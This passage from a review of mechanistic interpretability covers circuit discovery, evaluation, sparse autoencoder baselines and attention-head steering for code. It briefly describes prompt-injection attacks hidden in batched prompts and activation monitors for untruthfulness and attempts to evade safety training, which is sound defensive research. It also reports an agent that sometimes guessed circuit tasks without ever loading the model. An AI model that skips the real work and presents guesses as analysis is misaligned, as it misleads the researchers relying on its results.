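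Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes a head's output only along one chosen route. For each head, they altered the direct route to the model's output and measured the change in the score for Mary minus the score for John. The difference matters because a head that raises both scores equally does not help the model choose between the names. This test misses heads that work through other heads, so finding those requires patching the routes between heads too. They found 26 important heads.

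Testing thousands of connections by hand is slow. ACDC, an automatic method from 2023, tries removing connections one at a time and discards those with little effect, but it has to run the model again for each one. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass, which is much faster but less faithful.

Interpretation, the fourth step, means working out what each component does. Wang and colleagues noticed that head 9 in layer 9 attended strongly to "Mary" and guessed that it copies whatever name it attends to, so they called this type of head a name mover. To test the guess, they first checked whether greater attention to the right name went with a higher score for that name, and found a correlation above 0.81. They then took the internal vector for a name, calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that name,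 and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name appears among the top five tokens. It exceeded 95% for name mover heads, compared with under 20% for an average head.

This is stronger evidence than an attention map, which shows where a head reads but not what it writes. The copy score alone is not enough either, because it assumes perfect attention. Together, the attention pattern and the copy score show that the head attends to the right name and copies it.

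The last step is evaluation, for which Rai and colleagues give three criteria. F is how much higher the right name scores than the wrong one, on average.

- *Faithfulness* means that the circuit alone does what the model does. The researcher ablates every head outside the 26 and checks that F stays close to its value in the full model.
- *Minimality* means that every part of the circuit is needed. Ablating any of the 26 should noticeably change the behaviour.
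- *Completeness* means that nothing the model uses is missing. The researcher ablates the same random selection of the 26 heads in the circuit and in the full model, and F should change by a similar amount in both.

Completeness is the hardest criterion to grasp, but checking for it can reveal a mistake that checking for faithfulness can't. Suppose GPT-2 Small had a spare head that copied names only when head 9 of layer 9 was ablated. A circuit without the spare would still be faithful, because the spare does nothing in a normal run. But with that head ablated, the full model would still answer "Mary" and the circuit would fail. Minimality is also needed because the entire model is trivially a faithful and complete account of itself.

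Circuits vary widely in size. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that in Llama3-8B, addition and subtraction each use 6 attention heads and multiplication uses 20, along with all the feed-forward layers. That fits with the lower faithfulness of the *All for One* subgraph on multiplication. But counts from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different kinds of nodes. For example, one circuit for matching verbs to subjects, in a model with 70 million parameters, consists of fewer than 100 sparse autoencoder features.

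Circuits also depend on the dataset chosen at the start. Researchers have found that the methods generalize poorly to adversarial inputs, and the *All for One* subgraph failed on word problems. A circuit that passes all three tests on one sentence pattern may not explain how the model handles another.

### Comparing models and tasks

Much of this research uses small models, so its value for larger ones depends on universality, the extent to which the same features and circuits appear in other models and tasks. To study universality, a researcher first chooses whether to examine features or circuits, then chooses what to vary, which can be the model's size, training data, architecture or random starting weights, or the task. The researcher runs the same study in each case and compares the results to see how universal the features or circuits are, which is usually a matter of degree.

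Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal. Rai and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons may hide common features, because two models could store the same features in different combinations. Studies using sparse autoencoders do find highly similar features across models of different sizes and architectures. This is encouraging, but the features may reflect the text the autoencoders were trained on, so two autoencoders trained on similar text might produce similar features even if the models use the information differently.

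Evidence about circuits is also mixed. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time, appear in many language models. Merullo and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 reuses some of the same heads for indirect objects and for questions about coloured objects. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that heads for particular tasks emerge after models of different sizes have been trained on a similar amount of text. But Zhong and colleagues found that two models trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) can develop qualitatively different circuits when their starting weights differ. Chughtai and colleagues found something similar in another mathematical task.

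The favourable findings mostly concern single components in models trained on ordinary text, while the unfavourable ones concern whole algorithms in models trained on one mathematical task. Both can be true if models tend to develop the same parts but combine them differently. The uneven results for the *All for One* subgraph across models are consistent with this. A newcomer who finds a circuit in a small model should therefore expect to repeat at least the localization and evaluation steps in a larger one.

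### Where the categories overlap

The guide is most useful to someone who would otherwise choose a tool first. By following the procedure, a student with a working probe would learn that she needs an intervention to show that the model uses the feature. She might otherwise conclude this from the probe's score, which isn't enough to show it.

The branches overlap more than their diagram suggests. Researchers could look for a feature in a neuron that responds to French, and they could also explain that neuron's role through a circuit study. Rai and Yao's arithmetic neurons belong under both headings. Some circuits use autoencoder features as nodes, so an open-ended feature study has to come first. Rai and colleagues also class the study of a single component as circuit research, although it starts at the interpretation step and needs no circuit. The overlap matters little for planning an experiment,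 but it makes the guide a poor way to count or classify published work.

A more serious limitation is the survey's advice to pick behaviours the model performs well. This suits a first project, because a reliable behaviour is easier to trace, but a researcher who followed it strictly would never study the model's mistakes. The users in Yao's earlier studies most needed help when the parser was wrong.

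In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Xie, So and colleagues object that existing reviews mostly treat the field as an observational science, and they organize their own survey around changing models. Rai and colleagues review applications at length, so the criticism is only partly fair to them. But their three procedures end once the researcher has checked the explanation, with no step for using it to improve the model.

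## Open problems and the test of practical use, 2024 to 2026

The survey does make a case that such explanations are useful. Rai and colleagues point to four kinds of use:

- Editing knowledge. A researcher finds the components that store a fact and changes only those, so that a model that used to put the Space Needle in Seattle now puts it in Paris.
- Steering, which means changing internal activations while a model runs in order to change its output. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found autoencoder features for unsafe code and gender bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and changed its output by adjusting them.
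- Monitoring for safety. A detector reads the model's activations instead of its text and looks for directions linked to untruthfulness or to attempts to get around safety training.
- Removing spurious features. In a method called SHIFT, people look through the features in a classifier's circuit and delete those that have nothing to do with the task. The classifier then copes better with new data.

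Yao's lab has also worked on monitoring. Some companies save money by putting several questions into one prompt, which lets an attacker hide instructions in one question that affect the answers to the others. Yue and Yao (2025) trained a probe that detected such attacks with about 95% accuracy, according to the abstract on Yao's publications page, *Ziyu Yao*.

Rai and colleagues concede that most studies demonstrate applications only on "toy tasks" and don't compare them rigorously with other methods. Many circuit studies explain simple behaviours with no application. Critics call this "streetlight interpretability" because researchers search where it is easiest to look.

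Practical use is one of six concerns in the survey. The other five are:

- The techniques need too much computing power and too much human judgment to scale up easily.
- Researchers rarely know the true explanation, so they need benchmarks. Artificial models with known circuits help, but may not resemble real ones.
- People still have to think up the hypotheses by hand.
- Finding a feature for "kill" says little about a model's safety. Finding the proposition "I oppose killing humans" would say more.
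- Hardly anyone has tested whether mechanistic explanations help people work with AI.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, is a longer list that covers the same concerns about methods and applications and adds social and political questions about the field.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders have since been compared with the kind of baselines that the survey asked for, and they have mostly done worse. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making two Gemma models work a given concept into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894. Fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615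 and 0.741, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Even difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored higher than sparse autoencoders, at 0.239.

The autoencoders also did poorly at detecting concepts, scoring 0.695 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was partly because the researchers relied on automatic labels to choose features. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead, the score rose to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering.

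In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got further by labelling features with topic tags from Stack Exchange posts. Steering with their autoencoders worked about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. Their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and labels in each run, so a researcher with a particular concept in mind may not find a feature for it.

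In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. On 113 datasets, they compared choosing from several standard methods with choosing from those methods plus probes that use autoencoder features. Adding the autoencoder probes brought no consistent gain, even with few examples or unbalanced classes.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training autoencoders with some weights held at or near their random starting values. This should have made them much worse, but they scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. These results are slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because one version let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its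 random start, which leaves room to learn something real. But on artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variation, so good reconstruction is clearly not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the real features.

*Position* (2025) defends autoencoders as a way to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for, which none of these baselines can do alone. That seems right, but it greatly narrows the case for autoencoders. When researchers can already name the concept, a simpler method is the better first choice. Yao's own work supports this. In a 2025 paper, she and her collaborators improved models' reasoning by steering with autoencoder features, and also with directions computed directly from the activations. Her lab's two main steering projects since the survey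 work directly on attention heads.

### Amplifying the right attention heads

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a mistake, which the survey's advice to pick well-performed behaviours would have ruled out. Language models that write useful programs still sometimes fail to close their parentheses. The prompts look like this:

`#print the string 123`
`print(str(str(str(123`

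The correct continuation is four closing parentheses. The models' vocabularies have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the task is to pick one token out of four. The team tested four sizes of GPT-2, along with Pythia-6.9b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-7b. All seven models scored perfectly when the answer was one or two parentheses. Most did badly on three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four.

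Their method, RASTEER, ranks a model's components and then turns up the best ones:

1. On 350 training prompts for each length, record what each attention head and feed-forward neuron adds to the last token's residual stream.
2. Project each contribution onto the vocabulary. The component is right if it favours the correct token over the other three.
3. Sort the components by how many of the four lengths they get right at least 70% of the time. Break ties with the F1 score for how reliably a component promotes a token when, and only when, that token is right.
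4. Multiply the output of the top heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0, at every token and for every prompt.

Rai and colleagues call a mechanism sound if its component passes the 70% mark on at least two lengths, and faulty otherwise. By this standard, only 7 of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads were sound. One, head 0 in layer 30, was right almost every time on all four lengths, while the whole model averaged 96%. Evidently, the outputs of other components sometimes overrode this head's correct answer.

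Neurons are less flexible because each one can only add or subtract a fixed vector. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has the three- and four-parenthesis tokens near the top of its list and the single parenthesis near the bottom. With a negative coefficient it promotes the single parenthesis, and with a positive one it promotes both longer tokens, so it can't promote the four-parenthesis token without also promoting the three-parenthesis one.

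Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. Amplifying up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every length, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, which the team couldn't explain. The team used the same heads and the same constant for all four lengths, and accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed near perfect, so the method wasn't just pushing models toward longer tokens. Amplifying neurons did little, particularly in the smaller models.

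The team also tried ranking heads by their importance in a circuit, which they found by activation patching. This worked about as well in models with over a billion parameters but failed in the smaller ones. A follow-up test suggests this is because a head can be necessary for a behaviour but still be a bad one to amplify. Ten RASTEER heads took GPT-2 Medium to about 100%, but adding five circuit heads that work at earlier tokens cut it to 4%.

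It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The prompts for each length differ only in a three-digit number, so the test set is almost a copy of the training set, and the authors say that synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect. The circuit ranking was also the only rival method tested. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning briefly on the training prompts, might have fixed the problem too. The survey had criticized other work for leaving out these baselines.

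On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, amplifying the top 20 heads raised Llama2's score from 11.58% to 17.07% (nine more problems) and Pythia's from 10.36% to 10.97% (one more), but lowered CodeLlama's from 30.48% to 29.87% (one fewer). The method did no real harm, but CodeLlama, the model built for programming, didn't solve more problems even though it handled parentheses better.

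The team then applied the method to arithmetic with two numbers, amplifying 30 heads:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

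Llama3-8B tolerated this gentler intervention well, even though a little noise had ruined the 2024 ablation test on that model. All the large gains are in Pythia. The approach can only amplify a sound mechanism that a model already has, which may be why GPT-2 XL still can't add. It also assumes that a model's final scores are a simple sum of its components' contributions, so it can overlook components that work by suppressing others.

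### Steering toward safer code

Language models often write code with security holes, a practical problem that Yan and Yao (2026) addressed in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering five kinds of vulnerability, and used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws, to tell the safe programs from the vulnerable ones.

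The researchers looked for the responsible attention heads in two ways. They first used probes to measure how well each head's output distinguished safe code from vulnerable code. Then, for the 256 heads with the best probes, they set each head's output to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program changed. The two rankings were almost unrelated. For each vulnerability, the head with the largest causal effect ranked 64th or lower by probe, so relying on the probes would have led the researchers to the wrong heads. The most important heads may be among the 768 with weaker probes, which they didn't test by zeroing.

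Steering toward safety alone often made the programs worse at their job. The authors' solution, DuoSteer, adds two directions to a head's output z:

z ← z + α_s v_safe/σ + α_c v_correct/σ

Here v_safe is the average output on safe code minus the average on vulnerable code, and v_correct is the same difference between working and broken code, computed only on safe programs. The α values set the strengths, and σ is the normal spread of the head's output. Each term applies only at the heads that matter most for it, and these heads mostly differ between the two terms.

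| Vulnerability | Vulnerable programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

The abstract gives an average fall of 26.9% in vulnerabilities and a rise of 7.5% in correctness, but both figures are percentage points. The first should be 26.1, because 26.9 is correct only if the small rise for certificate checks is counted as a fall. The average vulnerability rate drops from 41.9% to 15.8%, a relative reduction of more than 60%, which is larger than the abstract suggests. Most of that reduction comes from two of the five vulnerability types.

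This study does have proper baselines. Listing the pitfalls to avoid in the prompt cut the average vulnerability rate to 16.8%, practically the same as DuoSteer's, but only 40.1% of the resulting programs were correct, compared with 65.2% under DuoSteer. Fine-tuning did worse than DuoSteer on both measures.

The comparison somewhat favours DuoSteer because Yan and Yao chose its settings for each vulnerability type using the test questions, of which there are only 51 to 70 per type. With settings chosen on separate data, it still beat the unsteered model on four of the five types. It also improved Yan and Yao's combined score on all five in a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B. That score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones, so it doesn't measure how many programs are both. The questions ask for short, isolated functions, and it is unknown whether the method works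 in a large codebase or a much larger model.

### Agents that explain circuits

Software can now find many circuits automatically, but people still have to work out what the parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents could help with this. It addresses two of the survey's concerns by providing a benchmark and a way to generate hypotheses automatically.

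The benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers that researchers built to carry out known programs. The team labelled the roles of 163 components in these models. One model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its first feed-forward layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results.

The agent, HyVE, takes one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a role for it, then designs an intervention to test the idea. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. Four language models took turns running it:

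| Model | Right category of role | Description quality (0–1) | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There are only five categories, and always guessing the most common one would score 44%. The descriptions are the harder test, and none of the models did very well on them.

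The three commercial models were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, their hypotheses nearly always followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half its code crashed. Claude's code ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. These models are already dated, and newer ones are likely to write code that crashes less often, but poor experimental design may be harder to fix.

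A correct answer was also poor evidence that an agent had analyzed the model. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases, it never loaded the model and guessed from the example inputs and outputs.

The team then tried HyVE on a real circuit, the *All for One* subgraph for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude described 8 of 10 components correctly, GPT-5.4 described 6, and Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, described 1. Gemini repeatedly treated components as causes because vocabulary projection showed the answer in them. One circuit is a small sample, but the result matches the concern the survey raised about artificial benchmarks. The team recommends using agents as assistants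 and keeping their failed experiments visible for a human to check.

### Yao's plans and the people who use the models

Yao's CAREER project continues both lines of work. According to George Mason University, her team will study how models apply syntax, recall programming knowledge and reason while they write code, and how training shapes those mechanisms. She also plans to have AI do much of the experimental work, so HyVE's trouble with validation is a problem for this project too.

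In her own comments there, she says that leading models may have hundreds of billions of parameters and that "the interpretability research community has not caught up." Neither RASTEER nor DuoSteer has been applied to models larger than about eight billion. She also wants the research to be useful, asking, "Can interpretability actually help us build better AI systems?" Young people, she said, should embrace AI but be careful about what they read from it. None of these remarks concerns regulation. The survey's case for AI safety is a joint statement by five authors.

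The survey's proposed benefits for human users have the least evidence. Rai and colleagues note that highlighting important words has generally failed to help people work with AI, and suggest the highlights were too shallow. Mechanistic explanations could do better because they show what the model does with the words and mostly rest on causal tests.

That would make the explanations more faithful, but people also have to be able to use them. In the lab's 2024 user study, detailed explanations slowed students down without making them more accurate, and an account of attention heads would be harder to follow than any explanation in that study. SHIFT is the survey's best evidence that people can use mechanistic explanations, but its human judges were repairing a classifier, which is a different task from deciding whether to believe an answer. RASTEER and DuoSteer avoid this problem by correcting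 the model's output directly, without showing the user an explanation.
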